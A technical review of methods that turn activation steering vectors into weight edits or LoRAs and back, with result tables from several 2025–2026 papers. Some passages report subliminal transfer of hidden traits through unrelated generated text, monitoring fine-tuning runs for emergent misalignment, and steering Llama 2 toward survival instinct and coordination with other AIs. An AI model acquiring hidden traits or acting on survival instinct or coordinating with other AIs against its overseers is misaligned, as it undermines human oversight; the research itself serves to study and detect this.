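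The norm of q equals the Frobenius norm of W, so an α of 0.04 changes the matrix by 4% of its norm in any layer. The edit is also linear in the steering vector if μ stays the same, so adding the edits for two traits is equivalent to making one edit with the sum of their vectors. Perin and colleagues estimate a separate μ for each trait, so in practice this equivalence is only approximate.

The main experiments edit W_O in 6 to 17 neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, and measure the effect with the persona-vector tests for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. The table gives trait scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, when a system prompt asks for the trait and the method is used to suppress it. The fine-tuned task vector comes from a rank-32 LoRA on all linear layers and trained input and output embeddings.

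| Model and trait | No defence | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Fine-tuned task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 58.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 79.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 26.0 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 53.7 | 5.3 | 14.6 | 32.3 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 12.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.5 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 0.1 | 33.7 |
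| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 10.5 |

Steer2Edit suppresses the trait slightly better than the training-free task vector in three of the six rows, but it does more damage to the model's general abilities. On Llama, it lowers MMLU scores by about four to six points, while the training-free task vector doesn't lower them. On Qwen, the model solved under 1% of GSM8K problems after the Steer2Edit edit against hallucination.

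Perin and colleagues tuned each method to increase the trait while keeping the text coherent, then reversed the sign to suppress it, so these suppression results are not the best each method can achieve. In the tests of increasing a trait, the training-free task vector beat both steering and Steer2Edit in five of six cases and trailed steering by 0.7 points in the other. It also scored higher than the fine-tuned task vector for hallucination and sycophancy, but lower for evil (63.3 against 95.6 on Llama). A trained rank-1 LoRA on the same W_O matrices would be a closer comparison, since it would have the same form as the training-free edit.

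Steering acted at one layer in these tests and the weight edits at several, which could account for much of the gap. Perin and colleagues checked this on Llama by applying both at layer 16 only, over a range of strengths, and the weight edit still gave more of the trait for the same MMLU score. This may be because the weight edit's effect varies with the input. They suggest that the advantage comes from encoding the intervention in the weights, but a bias would also do that, and it would give the same results as steering at every token.

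The edits also combined well on Llama. With all three suppression edits in place, it scored below 2 on every trait and 79.2% on GSM8K. Its GSM8K score was 55.0% with three combined steering vectors and 32.3% with three Steer2Edit edits. On Qwen, however, the combined training-free edits lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 69.6%.

The effects were smaller on tests unlike those used to construct the vectors. The edit to suppress evil raised Llama's score on a test of moral judgement from 50.1% to 55.5%, and the edit to suppress hallucination raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 37.6% to 39.2%. The near-total suppression in the table is therefore partly specific to prompts that openly ask for the trait.

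### Training a LoRA to imitate steering

Both formulas fix the shape of the edit in advance. Training a LoRA to imitate steering takes more work, but the LoRA can learn to act only under certain conditions. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) uses this approach to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stop reasoning sooner. The model writes a long chain of thought before each answer and often continues for thousands of tokens after it could have answered correctly.

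The halt vector is the average activation after the model becomes confident of the answer minus the average before that point, computed over chains of thought that end in a correct answer. Of the four layers tested, steering had the clearest effect on the length of the reasoning at layer 18 of the model's 28 layers, numbered from 0. A vector 10% as long as the average activation shortened the reasoning by 31%, but accuracy fell from 72% to 56%. At 25%, the model wrote a median of only 18 tokens of reasoning and got 12% of the problems right, because steering from the beginning stops the model before it has worked out the answer.

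The LoRA therefore has to learn when to apply the vector as well as how. For each training problem, Jayabahu and Adeleke cut the chain of thought at successive points, make the model answer immediately, and record the first point at which the answer is correct. At token t, the target for the activation at layer 18 is

h*(t) = h_base(t) + s(t) · c · u

where h_base is the original model's activation, u is the halt vector scaled to length 1, and c is 25% of the average activation length. The schedule s(t) reaches 1 at the recorded point and stays there. The loss adds the squared distance between h(t) and h*(t), divided by c², to the usual loss for predicting the text.

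The LoRA changes only the attention matrices in layers 0 to 18. Layers 19 to 27, which process the output of those layers, stay frozen. If they were trained too, they might learn to respond differently to the halt vector, and an activation that matched the target would no longer make the model stop.

#### Matching one number or the whole activation

A simpler objective, training the LoRA only to increase the activation's component along u, made the model worse. In the strongest version, the reasoning became 43% longer, accuracy on the training problems fell from 81% to 57%, and 39% of runs never finished reasoning, up from 5%.

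The problem is that many activations have the same component along u. Suppose u = (1, 0), the original activation is (0, 5), and the target component is 3. The activations (3, 5) and (3, −2) both satisfy the simple objective, but the second also changes an entry that later layers may use for something else. Matching the whole activation allows only (3, 5).

To test this explanation, Jayabahu and Adeleke measured how far each trained LoRA moved the activations in directions other than u. For every unit of movement along u, the LoRAs trained with the simple objective moved the activations at least 5.2 units in other directions, compared with at most 3.7 for those trained on the whole activation. More movement in other directions was also associated with lower accuracy.

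The explanation is plausible, but some of Jayabahu and Adeleke's measurements fit it poorly. They say that adding LoRAs to the MLP matrices worsens the results by giving training more freedom to disturb other directions. Yet the version with MLP LoRAs had the least sideways movement per unit of any version (2.1) and was still less accurate than the attention-only version. They also tried adding a penalty on sideways movement to the simple objective, which could have tested the explanation directly, but the penalty suppressed nearly all movement along u as well, so they rightly call that result uninformative.

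The successful LoRA also fell well short of its target, with a median shift along u of only about 8% of c. That figure covers all the reasoning tokens, including those before the recorded point, but it still suggests that the LoRA learned a much weaker shift than the one it was meant to copy. The weaker shift may not be a disadvantage, given what full-strength steering does to this model.

#### Length and accuracy

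Training used only 24 problems. The table compares the original model with the adapted one on five sets of new problems, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The first set contains 100 problems selected in the same way as the training problems, and the others are standard mathematics tests.

| Test set | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, LoRA | Reasoning tokens, original | Reasoning tokens, LoRA | Unfinished, original | Unfinished, LoRA |
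|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar problems | 84.5% | 83.5% | 6,617 | 5,014 | 7% | 2% |
| MATH-500 | 93.4% | 93.0% | 3,101 | 2,495 | 3% | 1% |
| AMC | 81.3% | 82.2% | 6,280 | 4,760 | 11% | 2% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2% | 49.2% | 10,413 | 7,898 | 31% | 6% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8% | 38.5% | 10,808 | 8,376 | 38% | 9% |

The LoRA shortens the reasoning by 20% to 24% with little change in accuracy. Part of the reduction on the AIME tests comes from runs that would otherwise have continued to the limit. The effect also depends on the vector's direction. Replacing the halt vector with a random vector of the same magnitude made the reasoning 3% longer on AMC, and replacing it with a vector that represents being on the right track made it only 2% shorter.

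The LoRA cut more from problems with more unnecessary reasoning, with a correlation of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.85) across the 100 similar problems. A vector stored as a bias would be active from the first token, when stopping is harmful. The LoRA improves on the steering it was trained to imitate because its training target included timing information that the vector alone lacks.

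The results above are averages over several randomly sampled answers per problem. When the model always picked the most likely next token, the LoRA did not shorten the reasoning on AMC, and accuracy fell from 77.1% to 68.7%. On AIME 2024, the reasoning became shorter, but accuracy fell from 46.7% to 40.0%. On the other two sets tested this way, the LoRA still shortened the reasoning without losing accuracy. These figures are noisy because they come from one answer per problem, but they make it less certain that the LoRA preserves accuracy under all decoding settings. The study also covers only one model. Jayabahu and Adeleke do not claim to beat the best methods for shortening reasoning, some of which cut considerably more tokens.

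### Imitation through generated text

A LoRA can also learn a steering vector without ever seeing the steered activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, train on text that a steered model wrote, even when the text has nothing to do with the vector's meaning. Their main experiment of this kind uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. They add a vector at one layer while the model reads each prompt, and have it write 100,000 sequences of numbers.
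2. They train a rank-8 LoRA on these sequences, starting from the original model with no vector.
3. They measure the average shift that training has produced in the activations at the steered layer, and compute its cosine similarity with the vector.

The similarity rose above 0.5 within 1,000 training steps for every vector tested, including vectors for pirate speech, Shakespearean style and happiness, vectors taken from an SAE, and even random vectors. A similarity of 0.5 is very high for two directions in a space this large, but it means that only a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the vector, so the LoRA also learns a good deal besides the vector.

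A model predicts text from a steered model better when the same vector is added to its own activations, so training on that text can reduce the loss by moving the activations in the vector's direction. Blank and colleagues measured this effect with a vector for loving cats, on number sequences from a model whose system prompt told it to love cats. Adding the vector to a model without the system prompt lowered the average loss per token from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the reduction from including the prompt.

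The student can learn the steering direction without changing its behaviour. Training the LoRA on numbers from the pirate-steered teacher made the student talk like a pirate. But the vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang had little effect on the teacher's speech, and little on the student's. If a vector steers badly, storing it in the weights this way won't improve it.

Under full fine-tuning, the similarity was lower, though still above 0.3 for every trait, and the behaviour transferred less often. Blank and colleagues call the effect weaker and less consistent than with a LoRA. Some of the difference may come from less training, since the full fine-tuning runs lasted 3 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, while the LoRA runs lasted 10 epochs at 0.0001. In a related experiment, where the teacher had a system prompt instead of a vector, full fine-tuning transferred no preference in any of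 three models.

The cat preference transferred with Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately, but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similar loss. Blank and colleagues trace this to a small fraction of LoRA parameters with very large gradients, which dominate the updates in plain gradient descent and mask the weak signal along the vector. They don't have a full explanation, and they could not replicate a concurrent report that plain gradient descent also works with suitable settings.

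The method needs a student and a teacher that start from the same model. Training Qwen2.5 7B on numbers generated by a copy of itself that favoured cats raised the share of answers naming the cat as its favourite animal from 2.0% to 67.7%. In Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes, the share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. This method is a less efficient way to store a vector on purpose than computing an edit directly from the vector. It matters more as a warning to developers who train on a steered model's output, since they may transfer the vector by accident and would not find it by reading the data.

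### Further training after the effect is stored

Fine-tuning doesn't change a steering vector that a developer adds at generation time, though the fine-tuned model may respond to it differently. If the vector is written into the weights instead, full fine-tuning can overwrite its effect, and a LoRA trained on top of the edited weights can learn an opposite shift.

Preventative steering suggests that later fine-tuning could cancel a steering vector stored in the weights as a bias. A LoRA trained on ordinary data with a trait vector switched on seems to learn to counteract the vector. A LoRA trained on a model with a stored vector would do the same, but because the stored vector is not removed after training, the LoRA would cancel the behaviour the developer wanted to keep. For example, a model edited to write briefly would probably lose its brevity if it were fine-tuned on long answers. If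 the model fit the new data equally well with or without the stored vector, training would not push the LoRA to counteract it.

The halt vector shows a similar conflict within a single training run. With 150 training problems instead of 24, the LoRA shortened reasoning on the similar problems by 19% after 4 epochs, but by only 0.2% after 12. Jayabahu and Adeleke attribute this to the text-prediction part of the loss, which trains the model to reproduce entire chains of thought, including everything it wrote after it could have answered. Deleting that later text raised the reduction to 23%, but left accuracy 11 points below the original model's. Averaging the weights of six LoRAs, each trained on 24 different problems, worked better and kept the reduction at about 25%.

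The loss that teaches the model to stop was active throughout those 12 epochs. Later fine-tuning would not include it, so the stopping behavior might fade faster, but Jayabahu and Adeleke do not test this by training the finished model on a new task. Sun and colleagues describe their edited models as compatible with existing fine-tuning software, but this does not show that the edit would survive the training. With the training-free methods, a developer can avoid the problem by fine-tuning first and computing the edit afterwards, since a new edit requires only forward passes and some matrix arithmetic.

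## Deriving steering directions from trained LoRAs

A developer can also extract a steering direction from a trained LoRA, usually to combine behaviours. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) explains that steering vectors often interfere when added together, because the shift from one vector distorts the activations that the next one acts on. Weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs tend to combine better. First-order steering is meant to give steering vectors the same advantage, while contrastive weight steering keeps the direction in the weights.

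### Task arithmetic on LoRAs

Task arithmetic means scaling, adding and subtracting task vectors. With two LoRAs, the combined update to a weight matrix is

ΔW(s) = s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths. Each product BA has to be computed before adding. Adding the thin matrices first would give (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which also contains B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, and no training run produced those.

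*Persona Cartography: Charting Language Model Personality* tests this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ten LoRAs, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five personality traits. Multiplying a LoRA by −1 reversed its effect. Combining a LoRA that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion produced roughly the same score on each trait as that trait's LoRA did alone. The traits were not fully independent, though. With five LoRAs active, MMLU scores were much more likely to fall once the LoRAs' strengths added up to more than about 2.

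### From a LoRA to a steering vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from the same sum. They train one LoRA per behaviour and treat a layer's activation h as a function of the strengths. At s = 0 the LoRAs are off. The derivative of h with respect to s₁ at that point shows which way the activation starts to move, and how fast, as the first LoRA is turned up. The derivatives for all the behaviours form the columns of a matrix, the Jacobian J. For small strengths,

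h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + J(x) s

where x is the layer's input. J still depends on x, so Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts. The columns of the average are the steering vectors, and a developer combines behaviours by adding s₁v₁ + s₂v₂.

For example, suppose one LoRA teaches bullet points and another teaches archaic language, and a layer with a single number x as its input produces

h = ( (2 + s₁)(1 + s₂)x, 3s₂x )

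The first entry is a product, like those in a gated MLP, and each LoRA changes one factor. At x = 1, the original activation is (2, 0), and its derivatives with respect to the LoRA strengths s₁ and s₂ are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (2, 3). Adding v₁ or v₂ to the original activation gives (3, 0) or (4, 3), which exactly matches the effect of turning on the corresponding LoRA alone at full strength. Adding both vectors gives (5, 3), but the true activation with both LoRAs on is (6, 3), because the sum omits the product's s₁s₂ term, which is nonzero only when both LoRAs are active.

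This error comes from curvature, the rate at which the slopes change as s grows. Kunda and colleagues bound the error using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measure this curvature. The error is at most half the squared length of s times the largest curvature between 0 and s, summed over the entries of h. In the example, the curvature is √2 and the squared length of s is 2, so the bound is about 1.41, and the true error is 1. At strengths of 0.1, the true error is 0.01.

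The other error comes from averaging over prompts. If a second prompt has x = 3, its derivatives are (3, 0) and (6, 9), and the averages over both prompts are (2, 0) and (4, 6). These averages are twice as long as the first prompt's derivatives and two thirds as long as the second's. Kunda and colleagues also bound this error. It is small if the prompts' activations are close together, or if the Jacobian changes little between activations.

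For a LoRA on W_down alone, the layer's output is exactly linear in s, so averaging is the only error. The steering vector is then BAμ, where μ is the average input to W_down. If a rank-1 LoRA's Az is 3 on half the tokens and −3 on the other half, BAμ is zero, and the steering vector does nothing even though the LoRA acts on every token. (The natural steering vectors of Wang and colleagues also average a LoRA's shifts, but they use the full shift instead of a slope.)

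### HeRD-Merging

Kunda and colleagues also propose HeRD-Merging (Hessian Regularized Differentiable merging), which is meant to make the LoRAs easier to approximate with vectors. It adds a correction for every combination of behaviours. For two behaviours, the update becomes

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + η s₁s₂R

where R is a new low-rank matrix and η sets its weight. The correction vanishes unless both behaviours are on. Three behaviours need four corrections, one for each pair and one for all three. Ten would need 1,013.

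Training has two stages. The first stage fixes η at 1 and uses gradient descent to train R so that the merged model's next-token probabilities match a target that multiplies the separate LoRAs' effects on each token's probability. For example, if a token has probability 0.1 in the original model, 0.2 with the first LoRA and 0.3 with the second, the LoRAs double and triple it, so its target is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6, before rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1.

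In the second stage, R is frozen and a least-squares method chooses η between 0 and 1. It penalises four things:

- mismatch with the target probabilities
- curvature, relative to the size of the slope
- variation of the slope across prompts
- the size of the corrections, relative to the original LoRAs

Dividing curvature by the slope prevents the method from reducing the penalty just by making every effect weaker. Choosing only η in this stage avoids computing how the curvature depends on every entry of R.

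There is a complication. The derivative of s₁s₂ is zero at s = 0, so the basic formula ignores R and gives exactly the same vectors as task arithmetic. An appendix therefore generalises the formula by approximating h as linear in the weight change ΔW(s) instead of in s. This produces a third vector, v₁₂, for the correction, and the developer adds

s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₁s₂v₁₂

Kunda and colleagues state that the results on curvature still apply, but this seems doubtful. In the example, an R that lowers the first entry by s₁s₂ would remove the curvature. The merged activation would then be (5, 3), which v₁ + v₂ already predicts. Adding v₁₂ = (−1, 0) would give (4, 3), which is wrong again. Low curvature in s makes the plain sum of vectors accurate, but the generalised formula needs the activation to be nearly linear in the weights.

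### Results on three writing styles

The experiments combine three behaviours: answering through an elaborate analogy, answering in bullet points, and using archaic, exaggerated language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training examples of each, and Kunda and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRAs on them. They tested all eight on-off combinations on 100 prompts and used classifiers to detect each behaviour. For each behaviour, they averaged the percentage of outputs that showed it over every combination that included it. The score is the average of the three results.

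| Model | Difference of means | Best other method | First-order, task arithmetic | First-order, HeRD | First-order, HeRD, all layers | Merged LoRAs, HeRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 24.5 | 25.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 31.6 | 39.2 | 40.7 | 42.5 | 35.4 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 26.2 | 31.3 | 31.8 | 32.0 | 34.3 | 68.5 |

The first four columns of scores are for steering at one layer. "Best other method" is the highest score among four more baselines, some of which compute a different shift for each input. First-order steering scores highest on all three models, but by a large margin only on Qwen. On Gemma, HeRD leads by 0.7 points, and analogies appear in 0.5% of the outputs that should contain them.

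One weakness of the comparison is that each baseline used the settings recommended in its own paper, not settings tuned for these styles, and steering strength can make a large difference. Kunda and colleagues also don't report text quality, so some of the scores could come from vectors strong enough to damage the writing. Several weak baselines still score about 30% on bullet points, which may be close to how often the models use them unprompted, but there is no score for an unsteered model to check this against.

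Kunda and colleagues say that their method is more accurate for both single and combined behaviours, but their scores pool the two. Each behaviour appears once alone, twice in a pair, and once with both of the others. Mistral's score of about 17% on analogies could therefore mean about 68% success alone and none in combination.

The effect of HeRD is easier to isolate. Its corrections are zero when only one behaviour is on, so it matches task arithmetic there, and the whole difference comes from the other three combinations. The gain of 9.3 points on Qwen is therefore a gain of about 12.4 points on combined behaviours. The corresponding gains are about 2.4 points on Mistral and 0.3 on Gemma. These gains may have little to do with curvature, because v₁₂ and its counterparts give the method extra trained directions for those combinations. Testing the vectors after the first training stage,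 before any curvature penalty, would help distinguish the two explanations.

The last two columns both use LoRAs trained at all layers, so the difference between them shows how much is lost by converting the LoRAs to vectors. The vectors score 11 points below the merged LoRAs on Qwen, 34 below on Gemma and 44 below on Mistral. Most of the loss on Mistral and Gemma is in analogies, where the merged LoRAs score 76.0 and 61.5 and the vectors score 0.3 on both. Adding a constant vector can apparently make a model more formal, but it does not make these two models invent an analogy and use it to answer.

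### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, derive a direction from a pair of LoRAs and never turn it into an activation vector. As for a persona vector, they have a model answer simple questions under opposing system prompts. They then remove the prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, giving weights θ₊ and θ₋. The direction is

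w = θ₊ − θ₋

Adding αw to the model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

The subtraction is meant to remove whatever both runs learned. Suppose weight space has two dimensions, one for the trait and one for the style of the training answers. If one LoRA moves the weights by (3, 2) and the other by (−2, 2), their difference is (5, 0), so the shared change in style cancels. The personality experiments found evidence of such shared changes. They included a control LoRA, trained in the same way as the others but with instructions to leave every trait alone. It had almost as much effect as the agreeableness LoRA on how often the model apologised for mistakes it had not made.

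Since w is the difference of two LoRAs of rank r, it is itself a LoRA of rank at most 2r. Its effect still depends on the input, unlike a persona vector's, and that may help on prompts unlike the training data. Fierro and Roger compared the two methods on several traits:

- Sycophancy: Activation steering was surprisingly weak on test sets far from the training questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing what the model claimed and not just its tone.
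- Sycophancy learned in fine-tuning: They trained a model on mathematics problems where the user suggests an answer and is always right, then tested it where the user is always wrong. Weight steering was again better at undoing the damage.
- Evil: Activation steering carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical behaviour. When the model reasoned first, activation steering also caused more mismatches between the reasoning and the final answer, though the results depended heavily on the question format.
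- Refusal: After training on GSM8K had weakened refusals, weight steering restored them for harmful requests phrased as school mathematics problems. Activation steering computed from the same refusal data did not. Simply mixing refusal examples into the training data also generalised surprisingly well.

Fierro and Roger describe their method as crude. They tested one kind of activation steering, persona vectors, and checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. One reader tried the idea on a small model and reported that it worked. It beat a carefully written prompt but trailed eight activation methods, though it was run at a weaker setting than the others.

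Perin and colleagues report independent figures from their tests of training-free task vectors. For comparison, the original GSM8K scores are 77.1% for Llama and 78.5% for Qwen.

| Model and trait | Trait increased, activation steering | Trait increased, contrastive | GSM8K, contrastive increase | Trait suppressed, contrastive | GSM8K, contrastive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 14.1 | 90.7 | 74.5% | 1.6 | 77.2% |
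| Llama, hallucination | 61.5 | 99.1 | 36.1% | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Llama, sycophancy | 63.9 | 87.1 | 77.4% | 24.9 | 77.6% |
| Qwen, evil | 8.6 | 65.6 | 76.7% | 0.0 | 15.7% |
| Qwen, hallucination | 89.0 | 100.0 | 63.8% | 0.0 | 74.6% |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 90.5 | 91.0 | 63.8% | 5.8 | 80.4% |

Contrastive weight steering outperforms activation steering in all six cases, in both directions. It also suppresses every trait better than an ordinary task vector from a single fine-tuning run. For increasing a trait, the ordinary task vector does better in three cases and worse in three, so the second fine-tuning run seems to help mainly with suppression.

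Suppressing hallucination in Llama left the model unable to solve the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, yet its MMLU score fell by only four points. MMLU is multiple-choice, so the edit probably damaged the model's ability to write out a solution more than its knowledge. Weight changes don't always combine without side effects either, because this damage carries over to combinations. Llama still solved 76.9% of GSM8K problems with the evil and sycophancy edits together, but it solved fewer than 2% with any combination that included the hallucination edit.

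### Monitoring fine-tuning with a weight direction

A direction in weight space can also help check a fine-tuning run. Fierro and Roger compute the cosine similarity between the run's weight change τ and a direction for evil. A high value suggests that training on the data made the model evil. With a few exceptions, the similarity separated runs on data that cause emergent misalignment from control runs. The check needs no prompts, so it could detect a trait that ordinary test questions don't reveal.

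LoRA worked better than full fine-tuning for deriving steering directions, possibly because the same training data produces more concentrated weight changes in a LoRA. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured how much of a weight update lies along a misalignment direction in Qwen2.5. After training on insecure code, the share was 3.7 times chance for a LoRA, but close to the baseline of 1.3 to 1.7 times chance for full fine-tuning.

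Monitoring activations is an alternative with more detailed results. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven activation directions while training LoRAs on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 468 checkpoints on data it had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. They also found that harmless fine-tuning can move activations a long way, so the pattern of movement across the seven directions matters as well as the distance, and a single cosine similarity can't show that pattern.

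Fierro and Roger are cautious about the method's practical value because it gives a single, possibly unreliable number. They add that it would miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning during generation rather than from a trait that training strengthened. The direction is also derived from traits that people can recognise and describe, so it may not detect subtler ones.

### Input dependence and run-time control

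A LoRA averaged into a vector can no longer respond differently to different inputs, which matters most for behaviours that should appear only in some contexts. *C-ΔΘ* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studies one such behaviour, refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. It compares three methods: a steering vector, a vector that a classifier switches on only for flagged prompts, and contrastive weight steering on W_down. The paper's own method changes only the parts of W_down that matter most for refusal. The table gives the percentage of requests refused in the crime category.

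| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | Llama 3.1 8B, harmless | Gemma 3 4B, harmful | Gemma 3 4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2 | 1.2 | 34.8 | 0.4 |
| Steering vector | 84.6 | 25.0 | 90.2 | 68.0 |
| Vector with classifier | 81.8 | 1.8 | 78.4 | 19.4 |
| Contrastive weights | 86.0 | 15.4 | 83.0 | 3.0 |
| Contrastive weights, restricted | 83.6 | 2.6 | 90.8 | 2.8 |

The plain vector makes both models refuse many harmless requests. On Llama, adding a classifier fixes this better than changing the weights does, so a developer can make steering depend somewhat on the input without a LoRA. On Gemma, the classifier is much less effective and the weight changes are clearly better. Each result comes from a single run, but every model tested refuses at least 22% of harmless requests when steered with the plain vector.

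A steering vector is easy to adjust for each request, but so are a contrastive direction and an unmerged LoRA, and the LoRA's shift still depends on the input. Converting a LoRA to a vector mainly saves memory and a little computation. For Llama 3 8B, 100 behaviours take about 26 megabytes as vectors in every layer, compared with 4.2 gigabytes as rank-8 LoRAs on all seven weight matrices in each layer.

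The conversion is therefore most attractive for a large collection of simple styles that should apply throughout an answer. Training the vectors might reduce the loss from conversion. First-order vectors are averages, and in the image models that Meral and colleagues studied, trained constant vectors recovered far more of a LoRA's effect than averages did. A developer could start from the first-order vectors and train them to imitate the LoRA. Before training, it would help to measure how much the Jacobian varies across prompts, which HeRD-Merging already does in its second stage. Large variation would be a reason to keep the LoRA, although Kunda and colleagues do not test how well this measure predicts the loss from conversion.

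## Steering a LoRA-adapted model at generation time

A developer can keep the LoRA and steer the adapted model instead of converting the LoRA into a vector. For example, a company might use a LoRA to teach Llama 3 8B to draft contracts and a steering vector to make some of its answers shorter. The two effects may not simply add up, because the vector also changes the LoRA's output.

### The cross term

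When steering changes the input to an adapted matrix, the output is

(W + sBA)(h + αv) = Wh + sBAh + αWv + αsBAv

The second term is the LoRA's usual effect, and the third is the vector's. The fourth, the cross term, appears only when both are applied. If Av, the LoRA's response to the vector, is zero, the cross term is zero too. Otherwise, B turns Av into an extra shift, which can strengthen, weaken or redirect the vector's effect.

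Let W be the identity matrix, s = 1, v = (1, 0) and α = 2, so that steering the original model shifts the output by (2, 0). A rank-1 LoRA with A = (1, 0) has Av = 1, so the cross term is 2B. The shift from steering is then (4, 0) if B = (1, 0), zero if B = (−1, 0), and (2, 2) if B = (0, 1), which is 45° away from v. With A = (0, 1), Av is zero and the shift remains (2, 0) for any B.

Huang and colleagues propose that the rows of A act as conditions and the columns of B as pushes. If so, adding a steering vector v with a large Av triggers a condition at every token, even where the text doesn't meet it. For example, a LoRA that reacts to signs of a factual error might react to all text if the steering vector resembled those signs.

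Merging the LoRA into the weights doesn't change the output, because the merged matrix W + sBA multiplies the same input, h + αv.

In a real layer, the stream is rescaled before it reaches the matrix, which creates a second interaction between steering and the LoRA. If αv is perpendicular to h and equally long, h + αv is 1.41 times as long as h. Rescaling then reduces the LoRA's response to h by about 29%, even if Av is zero. The original matrix's response to h shrinks by the same proportion.

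### Steering after the matrix

If the developer adds the vector to the matrix's output instead, the result is Wh + sBAh + αv, with no cross term. Xu and colleagues' formula for a single matrix also has no cross term, because they write steering as a change to the bias.

The term can return in later layers. A vector added at the output of layer 16 in Llama 3 8B becomes part of the input to the 16 layers above it, and any LoRA matrices there act on it. A LoRA confined to the first 16 layers would not act on the vector, but the two could still interact because the frozen layers above are nonlinear. In a gated MLP, for example, the shift caused by the LoRA might change one factor of a product while the vector changes the other.

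Removing the cross term requires Av = 0, which means v must be perpendicular to the LoRA's input directions (the rows of A). Making the LoRA's output perpendicular to v, as Adila and colleagues do for the outputs of a LoRA and an adapter, doesn't remove it. In the example, B = (0, 1) is perpendicular to v = (1, 0), yet the cross term is (0, 2).

A developer could meet this requirement by subtracting from v the part that A responds to. In each layer of Llama 3 8B, five of the seven matrices take the residual stream as input, so rank-8 LoRAs on all five respond to up to 40 directions. Over 16 layers, that is up to 640 directions, or about 16% of the 4,096 dimensions. A random vector would lose about 16% of its squared length, but a vector for a trait related to the LoRA's training could lose much more.

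Even this would be exact only in the first layer after steering, because later layers receive an altered version of the vector. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) measured the change that a vector causes in later layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up to the work on training one vector per layer. In the next layer, the change pointed in almost the same direction at every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average change. The similarity fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3. A LoRA in a later layer therefore receives a shift that varies from token to token, even though the developer added the same vector at every token.

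The derivation of the cross term gives the form of the interaction but not its size in a trained LoRA. A developer can estimate the size at one matrix by comparing the lengths of sBAv and Wv, which takes two small calculations. The developer still has to test how the interaction affects the text.

### Steering and fine-tuning for the same trait

The early experiment by Panickssery and colleagues allows such a test. They used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA, but the algebra is the same, with the full weight change ΔW in place of sBA. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice answers that showed a behaviour, then had GPT-4 score the model's open-ended answers to 50 prompts, with a maximum score of 10. The "sum" column below shows what the score would be if the separate effects of steering and fine-tuning simply added up.

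| Behaviour | Original | Vector only | Fine-tuning only | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 4.34 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 8.37 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.68 | 5.80 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.23 | 6.16 |
| Survival instinct | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 9.77 | 8.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
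| Refusal | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

For hallucination and immediate reward, the two effects add up almost exactly. For the other five behaviours, the combination falls short of the sum by 0.7 to 1.1 points. The survival instinct score may have been too close to the top of the scale to rise by the full sum. That can't explain the result for refusal, where the vector had no effect on the original model but lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 0.92. A term like αΔWv, which is absent from the original model, could produce this pattern, but so could other changes in the later layers. The scores also depend on GPT-4's judgement, and a one-point difference may not mean the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

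Fine-tuning away from a behaviour gave less predictable results. A model trained to avoid immediate reward scored 0.92 without steering and 6.00 with the vector. The original model scored 4.38 with the same strength of steering, so the training had made the model more responsive to the vector. A model trained away from survival instinct scored 0.00, and steering could not raise its score.

### Using a vector on a fine-tuned relative

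A developer who has a vector for the original model may want to reuse it after fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors computed from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, which Meta had trained further with human feedback. The vectors transferred best between layers 10 and 15. Vectors computed separately from the two models were also unusually similar around those layers.

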